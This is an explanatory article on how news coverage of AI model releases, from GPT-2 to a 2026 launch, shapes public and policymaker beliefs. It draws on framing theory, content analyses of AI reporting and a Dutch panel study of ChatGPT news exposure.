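# How News Coverage of Major AI Model Releases Shapes What Policymakers and the Public Believe

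## How does the release of an AI model become news?

A model release is when a company announces an AI model or makes it available, either to the public or to chosen users. The model is the trained program that a product runs on. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022, has run on a succession of models. Companies release new models often, and a major release sets off a burst of news stories within minutes. Most readers and most legislators cannot judge on the day what the model can do, so their beliefs about AI may depend a good deal on how journalists report the release. Communication researchers and political scientists have tried to find out whether this is so, but the effect of news coverage is hard to isolate because people also try the products themselves and officials also talk to the companies in private.

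### The day of a release

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 followed the usual sequence. Earlier that day, the company held a closed press briefing, which its president, Greg Brockman, ended with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's long-standing goal of building autonomous systems that outdo humans at most economically valuable work.) Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported on the technology site VentureBeat that OpenAI had also sent launch materials in advance. The article went online twelve seconds after 18:00 UTC. Seven seconds later, the news site Axios published *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), which quoted the same line from Brockman. The close timing was probably the result of an embargo, under which a company gives reporters information early and they promise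 not to publish before a fixed hour.

Most of what reporters get this way is the company's own description of its model, centred on benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. Further down, it included praise from customers who had tried the model early, including the trading firm Jane Street, which vouched for Astra's results on internal coding tests that nobody outside the firm can check. OpenAI published the technical report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the same day. A system card is the document in which a developer sets out its safety tests and their limits.

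The first stories kept close to this material. Campbell's (2026) Engadget headline was *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* ("aligned" means, roughly, that a model behaves as its makers and users intend). In Semafor, Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported OpenAI's claim that Astra surpassed the best models of its rival Anthropic. Both writers attributed the claims properly, but attribution doesn't show whether a claim is true. A day later, The Next Web (2026) was less enthusiastic about the talk of AGI and pointed readers to the benchmark figures as more concrete evidence, though OpenAI had published those too.

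Corrections and outside checks come after the first news stories. On 9 September, six days after the "most aligned" headline, OpenAI qualified that claim by adding to the system card's alignment section that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Most outside researchers could not run Astra while reporters were writing their stories, because OpenAI gave it first to a limited set of organisations and to paying customers only over the following days. Experts who comment on launch day are mostly reacting to the same post, scores and system card as the journalists who call them.

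Lack of access explains part of this dependence, and the economics of news explain much of the rest. In Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, from 2023, Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said that AI coverage "tends to be led by what the companies say". In a 2019 post that Zeus News carries, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton argued that editors want more stories from fewer people, and that the blogs of famous AI labs supply a steady stream of just about trustworthy ones, which other outlets then paraphrase. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that the coverage lacks follow-up. It takes time to find out whether the product worked and whether anybody adopted it, and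 by then newsrooms have moved on to the next launch.

### An early case: GPT-2

The same process was already under way on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2. OpenAI had trained this language model, tiny by today's standards, on eight million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for a page or more in passable prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included a benchmark table in which GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reading, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. It also included sample texts, one of them a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had chosen the samples by hand, and in the main text that getting a good one took a few tries.

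OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), along with the training data and training code. It published a technical paper and a smaller version about 8% of that size. OpenAI said it was concerned that people might use such models to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

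Little of the hedging reached the headlines. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under embargo, according to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI let us generate text with an AI model* drew on a phone briefing and hands-on access to two trained models. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model, though journalists had. Wired ran its story as "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the Guardian told its readers to brace for "the robot apocalypse". The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) appeared the next day, with OpenAI's post as its only named source. That post never uses the phrase "too dangerous". OpenAI's staff later explained that they had not known the model to be dangerous but had been unable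 to rule it out. The articles were often better than their headlines, and even The Next Web, in an otherwise scathing piece, granted that most of the reporting had depth.

Researchers reacted within a day, many of them with irritation. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the academic mood as a belief that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had held it back to generate hype. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher himself, thought his colleagues were missing why laypeople were stunned. He estimated that because GPT-2 had about ten times the parameters of its predecessor, making a copy would take some 80 graphics processors for a month, at a rental price of around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Withholding the model would therefore delay copies by a couple of months and stop only people without $100,000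 to spend, who were not the likeliest to run a serious disinformation campaign. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

Better evidence about GPT-2 emerged over nine months. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August 2019 and shared the full model with outside research partners, an approach it called staged release. The pauses left time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). By August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had first picked out the model's better articles. People still disagreed about the original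 decision. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a body to which OpenAI belonged, called it a useful experiment, while Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy, objected that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

In early November OpenAI released the full model, writing in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the half-size model's text 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. But partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's text, a rate the company considered too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone.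 Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019) reported all this under a title that still used the phrase from February.

Nine months without detected misuse is weak evidence that the concern about GPT-2 was a false alarm, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. The case is more useful as a record of what happened to a claim between the company's post and the headlines. The Next Web thought that the general public probably believed the headlines, but it offered no survey to support this.

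### Simon's hype cycle

The reaction to GPT-2 went from alarm to something calmer in under a year. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, described roughly the same pattern to Columbia Journalism Review for news about new technologies in general. A technology arrives with promises and expectations. Coverage then runs to extremes, with some people predicting the end of an industry or of democracy and others a utopia. After a few months, more nuanced stories about real effects appear, and the cycle cools.

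This is an experienced observer's description, not a measurement. The magazine compared it with counts of stories about ChatGPT, which matched it only loosely. Online coverage did not really climb until January and February 2023, about two months after the launch, around the time Microsoft added a ChatGPT-powered chatbot to its search engine and Google announced a rival. Half a year after the launch, coverage showed little sign of cooling. One plausible reason is that the next model now arrives, with new promises, before reporters get to the sober stories about the last. In 2026 Simon told Straight Arrow News that journalists tended to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny and focused on big releases while underestimating the effects AI already has. Story counts also don't show whether the tone of coverage follows his pattern, which would require reading and classifying the articles.

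### Agenda setting, framing and focusing events

Researchers study this coverage with theories that are decades older than ChatGPT. One of them, agenda setting, is the power of the news to influence which subjects people and officials think important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw were the first to test it empirically, in "The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media" (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and found that the answers closely matched the issues in the news at the time. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, later counted more than 300 published studies of the effect. Most comparisons gave a correlation of +0.50 or higher between the media's ranking of issues and the public's, where +1 would mean an identical order.

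A correlation like that does not show which way the influence runs, since voters and editors may both be reacting to the same war. McCombs also cites panel studies and laboratory experiments, which address part of the problem. He found that the effect varies with the reader. The correlation with newspaper coverage was +0.68 among people who thought a topic relevant and felt unsure about it, and +0.29 among those who felt little need for guidance. Many people seem unsure about AI. In a Fox News poll of April 2023, about half of American voters called themselves not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT. It is less clear that people find AI relevant, and without relevance even heavy coverage can fail, as when months of news about President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky did not persuade most Americans to judge his presidency by it.

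Agenda setting concerns whether people think about AI, and framing concerns what they take it to be. A frame is the angle of a story. Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." so as to promote a particular problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy (quoted in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*). Under a race frame, a new model is a move in a contest between countries or companies, the problem is falling behind, and the obvious remedy is to speed up. Under a doom frame, the same model is a step towards catastrophe, and the remedy is to slow down or stop. Under a shock frame, it is a sudden break with everything before it, and under a disappointment frame, it is proof that progress has stalled or that the sellers promised too much.

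A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a subject at the same time. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland made it precise in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition (quoted in full in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021), the event must be sudden and relatively rare, it must harm a particular area or community or reveal the possibility of such harm, and policymakers and the public must learn of it virtually at once. Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because many disasters change nothing. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings repeatedly draw attention and seldom change the law.

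A model release passes this test only in part. It is sudden and everyone learns of it at the same time, largely because the company planned it that way. But releases are no longer rare, and the harm is usually still in the future and not tied to a particular place. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, still treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event, arguing that societies also use staged occasions to work out what a technology means. This is a looser sense of the term, so Birkland's findings about oil spills may not apply to it.

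### Three routes to a changed mind

A release can also change what people think without news coverage, through their own use of the product or through private briefings. ChatGPT had over a million users within days, and Rauchfleisch and colleagues stress that people could form their opinions of it at first hand. In April 2026, Anthropic showed Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to select partners instead of the public. Marcus, a critic who complains in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that AI companies have used warnings as publicity since GPT-2, mentions "hushed meetings in Washington" about the model. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that by June officials wanted to review new models before the public saw them. SiliconANGLE described a memo according to which the government would approve access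 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

News coverage, firsthand use and company presentations can reach the same people in the same weeks. Someone may read about a chatbot and try it the next day, so the trial is partly a result of the article and partly a separate explanation for what that person comes to believe. A senator may see the headlines, try the product and attend a company's presentation before giving a speech. The headlines are archived, but the presentation usually leaves no public record, so anyone who later tries to work out what shaped the speech will tend to overestimate the influence of the press.

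Changes in who is talking also make public reaction harder to read. Rauchfleisch and colleagues analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in its first two months. The tone grew more critical, mainly because sceptics joined later, many of them people who write for a living. The early enthusiasts mostly had not changed their minds, but anyone tracking only the average tone would have seen what looked like the public turning against ChatGPT.

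Researchers have some ways of separating the effects of these routes. A restricted release, in which only selected organisations may use the model, usually for safety reasons, closes the product route for almost everybody else. In February 2019, for example, most people could learn about the full GPT-2 only from the news. A restricted release is less useful for studying officials, who may be getting more private attention than usual at the time. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people different texts to read and compare their answers, which isolates the effect of the text but in an artificial setting. A linkage study matches what people say they read with what those outlets published, then tracks changes in their views. This captures people's real reading habits, but the researchers cannot control who tries the chatbot.

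## What do news reports say about new models?

Measuring how release coverage affects readers requires first knowing what it contains. Researchers usually study this through content analysis, in which they collect all the articles from chosen outlets and dates that fit certain rules, then classify each one using trained readers, a word-counting program or, increasingly, a large language model. Most of this work covers AI news as a whole, and few studies examine model releases separately. The findings look contradictory at first, because some researchers conclude that the press hypes AI and others that it mostly warns about it.

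### One headline for each frame

The race, shock, doom and disappointment frames are easy to find in major outlets. In May 2023 the New York Times ran "In Battle Over A.I., Meta Decides to Give Away Its Crown Jewels", a race frame that presents Meta's decision to share its language model LLaMA as a move against rival companies. The Axios headline that quoted OpenAI's "Welcome to the AGI era" is a shock frame that OpenAI itself supplied.

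Christine Emba's June 2022 Washington Post column, "If Google's AI is truly alive — now what?", is an example of the doom frame. After a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, Emba warned that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal published "Tech Giants Pour Billions Into AI, but Hype Doesn't Always Match Reality", which uses a disappointment frame, in which the problem is that companies promised too much.

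Examples like these show that a frame exists but not how common it is. Researchers mostly haven't counted these four frames themselves, but they have counted related features of news stories, such as benefits and costs, the moral of a story, the risks it mentions and the tone of its words.

### Caution, hype and North American gloom

The last two articles are among the 208 that Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen analysed in *Disappointment or hype?* (2026). All 208 mention AI in the title or first paragraph and appeared in the New York Times, the Washington Post or the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded them on 40 variables, with high agreement. The benefits of AI were presented as outweighing the costs in 46% of the articles, and the reverse in 37%.

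The coverage was mildly favourable but restrained. Most articles contained neither hype rhetoric (revolutions, breakthroughs, comparisons with fire or electricity) nor disappointment rhetoric, and disappointment was the more common of the two. Over half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. Only five of the 208 raised the fear of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned human extinction. When hype appeared, it was often limited to a sentence or two connected to someone developing the product.

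The sample is limited because it ends five months before ChatGPT's launch, during a dip in AI coverage. Vicsek and her colleagues think that catastrophic stories became more common afterwards. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester summary, describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of the New York Times, De Volkskrant (Netherlands) and Folha de S.Paulo (Brazil) from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the launch. They too found less hype than critics of the press allege. All three newspapers tended to present AI as unavoidable while leaving open where it would lead. They all compared it to nuclear weapons or to climate impacts. Magalhães thinks that treating AI as inevitable serves the large technology companies, and that reporters should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

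Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked what lesson a reader takes from a news story. They collected 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024, and added 4,000 articles on other subjects for comparison. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, read each article, wrote its moral in one sentence and reduced that to two or three keywords. The keywords for North American stories tended towards "skepticism", "risk" and "greed", and away from "progress", "prosperity" and "cooperation". The share of stories with a cautionary moral was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America than in the other regions.

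The comparison articles help to test whether North American journalists are especially worried about AI or more negative in general. By the models' estimates, 33.1% of North American AI articles were negative, against 12.8% to 14.7% elsewhere. But 40.8% of North American articles on other subjects were also negative, so the newspapers were, if anything, less negative when they covered AI. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0.

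The 5.0 figure is harder to interpret than the plain comparison of 33.1% with 40.8%, because cautionary tales are usually negative and holding negativity constant removes part of what is being studied. The 4,000 other articles aren't a random sample of the news, though. Piper and Pearman drew them from articles that matched a search for "AI" but mentioned it only in passing or by accident (an "Air India" story, for example). The two models also agreed only modestly on which keywords were most frequent, although human raters found most keywords from both at least moderately relevant.

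### Which risks reporters write about

Cautious coverage of AI can express worry about jobs, deepfakes or the end of the world. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o identified 12,385 articles, about four in ten, that reported actual or possible harm from AI. It then sorted the harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

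Social, economic and environmental harms were the most common category overall, appearing in 37.3% of the American articles that reported harm and 44.6% of the South African ones. Misuse by malicious actors was a close second, and was the most common category in some countries, including Australia (38.6%). Risks from the way people use AI, such as relying on it too much, appeared in only 9.3% of articles across the six countries.

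In the United States, coverage of AI harms varied with the outlet's politics. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about AI harms and 36.2% of left-leaning outlets', and the two groups described different kinds of misuse. Right-leaning outlets worried that governments would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning outlets worried that it would help far-right conspiracy theorists make baseless claims of voter fraud. They also covered different safety failures, with left-leaning outlets writing about chatbots whose guardrails break easily and right-leaning outlets about AI that might annihilate humankind.

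*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) is a wider study by the same three researchers, covering 42,853 articles from 27 countries over the same months. Of the 16,312 articles that reported harm, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and election deception, 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination, and 7.24% mentioned existential risks, meaning the loss of control over AI or the end of humanity. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks most often, at 9.1%, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets.

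The 7.24% is a share of the articles that already contained a harm, and it falls to under 3% of all the AI articles collected. The doom frame was therefore rare in ordinary AI coverage up to October 2024, almost two years before the extinction warnings of September 2026. The estimate is rough. On a hand-labelled test, GPT-4o scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms (0.90 with the simpler seven-category scheme), and it put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category. In both studies the researchers could download only a minority of the articles they had located, partly because of paywalls, so the elite newspapers that Vicsek and her colleagues studied are probably under-represented.

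### Who gets quoted

Vicsek and her colleagues coded 208 articles. Three quarters cited someone who currently worked for a company, while 35 cited government sources and eight cited activists. Articles emphasised benefits more often when they cited people invested in the product. Of the 52 that cited only invested people, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 46% of the 115 that also cited others and 12% of the 41 that cited no invested party. The invested sources included university researchers describing their own systems, who were often about as enthusiastic as vendors.

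This does not prove that quoting a vendor makes an article friendlier. A reporter covering a product demonstration will call the company, while one covering a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match will call the victim's lawyer, and the two articles would differ in tone regardless of whom they quoted. There is also some evidence that reporters can resist their sources' influence. When only invested parties were quoted, 38% of New York Times articles still emphasised costs, because the journalists added their own criticism. The figure at the Wall Street Journal was 7%.

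The broadest figures on coverage since the DeepSeek R1 launch come from Carma, a commercial firm that sells media monitoring and evaluation. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* covers 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets across 37 markets. Chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators. Among AI leaders, OpenAI's Sam Altman received 33% of the attention, Elon Musk 27%, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 4%. OpenAI received 22% of all coverage of companies and Anthropic 4%, so Anthropic, a safety-minded rival, had much less opportunity to influence how stories were framed, at least in 2025.

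Carma also found that 57% of the coverage was positive, and that optimism spiked around model launches, big conferences and investment announcements and then faded. This pattern would be expected if launch stories rely on launch materials. But the finding is weaker evidence than the academic studies provide, because Carma does not explain in its article how it decided that a story was positive, and it has a commercial interest in striking findings about brands.

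Claims about the effects of narrow sourcing rest more on argument than on measurement. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* describes a feedback loop in which the people reporters quote come to define what AI is and whom it serves, and therefore which options policymakers see. Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* examines the related question of whom the press holds responsible for ethical problems with generative AI. It found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal pointed to society-level causes and solutions more often than to individuals.

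### Does the tone change when a model comes out?

Unlike these studies, Daniel Paluch's master's thesis at the University of Vienna compares the weeks before a release with the weeks after it. For *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) collected 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets, all containing the exact phrase "artificial intelligence". The program LIWC-22 scored each article's emotional tone from its words, with higher scores for more positive language. A second index compared hopeful and fearful words about the future.

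The event-window test uses only articles from the 30 days before and the 30 days after a release date, such as 30 November 2022 for ChatGPT. It fits one straight line to the tone of the earlier articles over time and another to the tone of the later ones, adjusting for the fact that some outlets are always gloomier than others. It then compares the slopes of the two lines. If the tone was level before the release and began to sink afterwards, the second line will slope downwards. A statistical test indicates how easily a difference that large could arise by chance.

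Paluch compared trends in the tone of news coverage before and after the releases of GPT-1 (June 2018), GPT-3 (May 2020) and ChatGPT. Across the outlets as a whole, the trend changed reliably only after GPT-3. Before that release, tone was rising by 0.015 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the articles' scores spread) a day, which is statistically indistinguishable from flat. Afterwards it fell by 0.028 a day. The change held up after a correction for testing three releases. The index of hopeful and fearful words about the future did not shift after any release.

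An event-window test can attribute the effects of other news from the same period to a model's release, so it isn't good evidence that GPT-3 frightened journalists and ChatGPT didn't. GPT-3 came out as a research paper, of interest mainly to specialists. In the month that followed, after the murder of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all ended or restricted sales of facial recognition to police, and coverage of those decisions often used the words "artificial intelligence".

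Comparing slopes can also miss real changes. Suppose that tone is flat for 30 days, drops on release day and then stays flat at the lower level. Coverage is gloomier after the release, but both lines have a slope of zero, so the comparison finds nothing. The method can also miss delayed reactions. Coverage of ChatGPT, for example, climbed only after Paluch's window had closed. According to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of posts on that social network, specialists noticed the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as soon as it was released on 20 January 2025, but the wider public reaction peaked a week later, when DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT in Apple's American app store and AI stocks plunged.

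After ChatGPT, the average tone hardly moved because the trend turned upwards in left-leaning and centrist outlets and downwards in right-leaning ones. Such subgroup results call for some caution, however. For centrist outlets around GPT-1, Paluch reports a slope change of 0.258 standard deviations a day, which would mean swings of several standard deviations within weeks. That probably reflects a small number of articles rather than a collapse in tone. Paluch also notes that the sample leaves out articles that say "ChatGPT" or "large language model" but never "artificial intelligence", a limitation that matters more with each successive release.

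Comparing levels instead of slopes avoids the first of these problems. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) did this with Reddit posts. After Anthropic released Claude 4, the share of positive posts rose by 5.3 percentage points and the share of negative posts fell by 10.5, largely because the coding tool Claude Code became publicly available at the same time. Sentiment worsened most after the release of DeepSeek R1, mainly because many new users repeatedly failed to get access. These posts are reactions from people trying to use the products, so they are little evidence of how newspapers affect opinion, but they show that a release can shift opinion without news coverage.

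### How the press framed "open" models

Some companies publish a model's weights (its trained parameters) so that others can download and run it, but whether this is wise is disputed. Paris, Guo and Moon, in *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, read 223 articles that discussed the practice, published between January 2020 and March 2025 in Le Monde, China Daily, USA Today and the three American dailies that Vicsek and her colleagues studied. Company news and model releases were the main subject of 94 articles, compared with 43 for governance and 25 for safety and security.

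News coverage clustered around particular launches. In a sample covering more than five years, 35% of the articles appeared in the ten weeks after the release of DeepSeek R1, which commentators compared to Sputnik. The share was 65% at China Daily, a state-run newspaper, and 19% at the New York Times.

Of the articles, 66% mentioned a benefit of openness for society, such as faster innovation or independence from big companies. Only 32% mentioned a risk to society, such as deepfakes or help with weapons, and 26% mentioned advantages for the company releasing the model. China Daily was consistently positive and never described openness as a matter of debate. Elsewhere, reporters were careful with the most contested claim, that openness improves safety, and presented it as somebody's opinion 87% of the time. The idea of an AI race was an important part of the case for openness. One article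 by Cooper and James argued that if the American government stamped out open-source AI, it would risk "ceding space to China and others". Paris and colleagues see a kind of fatalism in this argument, because it treats whether openness is good for society as irrelevant.

They also found that reporters often got the facts of a release wrong. Of 92 definitions of openness in the articles, 35 referred to source code and six to weights, although the weights are what companies shared for most of these models. One article called the DeepSeek app "completely open-source" when the app was proprietary. Others described Meta's first LLaMA as open source, though Meta gave it only to academics, case by case. These mistakes matter because a reader who wrongly thinks anyone can inspect a model's training data may trust the model for that reason.

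### Why the studies disagree

The argument that the press hypes AI rests partly on a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors examined 30 studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". The Reuters Institute cites it in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. But the review dates from 2023, and most of the coverage in those studies predates ChatGPT. Sun, Ünlü and Johri (2025), in *The Narrative Construction of Generative AI Efficacy by the Media*, list later work with mixed findings. Ryazanov and colleagues found more attention to threats after ChatGPT's launch, while Karanouh found that mainstream media coverage of ChatGPT was more positive than negative.

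Studies can produce different results just because they sample different outlets. In the study of three American dailies, the same coders found that benefits predominated in 58% of Wall Street Journal articles but 29% of Washington Post articles. The Journal supplied nearly half of the sample. If each newspaper counted equally, the lead of benefits over costs would shrink from about nine points to under two.

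Differences in units and classifiers also affect the results. One team scores headlines and another scores whole articles, and a percentage calculated only from articles that report harm looks alarming beside one calculated from all articles. Sun and colleagues studied 198 articles about ChatGPT in American higher education and found the coverage generally positive, except on college admissions and entry-level jobs. Their classifier was trained on 21 hand-labelled articles and tested on nine, so its 88.89% accuracy means it labelled eight of the nine correctly. It also had to label every article positive or negative, whereas Piper and Pearman allowed a neutral label.

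A deeper problem is that hype and warning aren't opposites. An article can focus on benefits without exaggerating them, as many in the Wall Street Journal did. In Paluch's data, emotional tone fell slightly between 2018 and 2024, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while talk about the future became more hopeful. Some warnings are also a form of hype, which Vicsek and colleagues, borrowing another researcher's term, call "doomsday hype". A story that a new model may escape human control will score as negative on almost any of these measures, but it also presents the model as extraordinarily powerful.

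## Did news coverage of ChatGPT change what the public believed?

Content analysis shows what newspapers printed about AI, but readers can skip an article, disbelieve it or forget it. To find out whether coverage changed anyone's mind, researchers need data on both what people read and what they think, and few have collected both. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, of which nearly 60% were surveys and only 3.2% analysed news media. The closest test for ChatGPT comes from the Netherlands, where heavier news readers heard of the chatbot sooner, but what they read had no detectable effect on what they thought of it.

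### The Dutch panel

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT followed the pattern of a moral panic, an old idea from sociology. In a moral panic, public debate turns intensely negative about a group or thing seen as a threat, and theorists usually give the press a large part in starting it. Radio, computer chat and social media all set off such worries. If ChatGPT had followed the pattern, Dutch coverage would have grown and become more negative during 2023, and the people who read the most of it would have become the most worried.

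Their linkage study combines an analysis of news coverage with a survey. For the news part, they collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT, published from January to October 2023 by eight newspapers and three online-only outlets. Software translated every sentence about ChatGPT into English, and a language model labelled it positive, neutral or negative. An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones. On 100 test sentences, the model's labels agreed fairly well with a human coder's (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

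For the survey half of the study, the researchers questioned the same Dutch adults four times during 2023. After quality checks, 1,212 people remained in the January–February round and 750 in the September–October round. All respondents said whether they had heard of ChatGPT. Those who had heard of it also rated, from 1 to 7, how large its effect on society would be and whether it would make society worse (1) or better (7). In an earlier round, respondents had reported how many days in a typical week they read each outlet.

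Dubèl and colleagues joined the two halves with an exposure score. For each person and each outlet, they multiplied the days per week that the person read it by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the four weeks before the survey round. They added up the results for all 17 outlets (print and online editions counted separately) and took the natural logarithm:

exposure = ln(days₁ × articles₁ + days₂ × articles₂ + … + days₁₇ × articles₁₇)

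Suppose Anna reads a news site every day and a newspaper twice a week, and in the past four weeks the site ran 10 articles about ChatGPT and the newspaper ran 20. Her total is 7 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 110, and her score is ln 110, or about 4.7. Bram reads one newspaper five days a week, and it ran four such articles, so his total is 20 and his score is about 3.0. The totals put readers in a sensible order, though they have no natural unit (Anna cannot have read 110 articles, since her outlets published 30). The logarithm keeps the few heaviest readers from dominating the results, because doubling the total always adds 0.69 to the score.

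Anna and Bram are 1.7 apart, which is about one standard deviation of the real scores.

### Sooner to hear, no quicker to judge

By the first round of 2023, 56% of the panel had heard of ChatGPT, and by the last round 88% had. At each round, Dubèl and colleagues took the people who had not heard of it the time before and compared those who now had with those who still had not. People with heavier exposure tended to learn of it sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, television news, social media use, digital skills and optimism about technology. Their model predicts a 49% chance of having learned of ChatGPT for a person with average exposure, compared with 45% at one standard deviation below the average and 54% at one above.

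That difference is real but modest. One standard deviation more exposure multiplies the odds of having heard of ChatGPT by about 1.2, while higher rather than medium education multiplies them by about 2.5.

It is also less certain that the articles caused people to hear of ChatGPT. People chose how much news to read, and those who read a lot may have been likely to hear of it anyway. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, but the article counts start in January 2023. Some of the 56% must have heard of it in December, before any of the articles in their score had appeared. For them, the score describes what kind of reader they are but not how they found out. This matters because the first round supplies well over half of the model's observations. Anyone who answered "no" to the question about ChatGPT had heard of it by the next round, if only from the survey.

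To test whether coverage changed opinions, Dubèl and colleagues also weighted each outlet's contribution by the tone of its articles, which gave an estimate of how much negative, neutral and positive coverage each person had seen. These estimates did not predict a person's rating of ChatGPT once their rating in the previous round was taken into account. The coefficients were −0.01 for negative news, −0.01 for neutral news and 0.04 for positive news, all within the range that chance would produce. Coverage that used stronger or more emotional language about ChatGPT also didn't change how large an effect people expected ChatGPT to have.

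The standard error for positive news is 0.03, so the data are compatible with anything from a tiny negative effect to a positive one of about a tenth of a standard deviation, or 0.13 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers would almost certainly have noticed if newspapers had shifted their readers' views by a whole point. They could have missed an effect of a twentieth of a point, and effects that small can add up over years of coverage.

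Errors in the score blur the difference between heavy and light readers, which makes a true effect look smaller than it is and more likely to be missed. People reported their reading once, from memory, and a regular newspaper reader may skip every story about computers. Dubèl and colleagues reasonably reply that the same rough measure detected the effect on awareness. But the opinion test has another source of error, because it also relies on software to judge the tone of translated sentences correctly.

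Another problem is that more than a third of the panel dropped out between the first and last rounds of 2023, and the opinion results are based on 843 people. Because the panel was online, its members are probably also more comfortable with technology than the average Dutch adult.

The limitation I would weigh most heavily is one that no larger sample could fix.

Dutch newspaper coverage of ChatGPT rose early in the year and then subsided, while the share of negative sentences about it fell and the share of neutral ones grew. Because the coverage showed so little alarm, Dubèl and colleagues could not observe how alarm affects readers, and they acknowledge that a fair test of the theory would need an actual panic.

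### Switzerland before and after the launch

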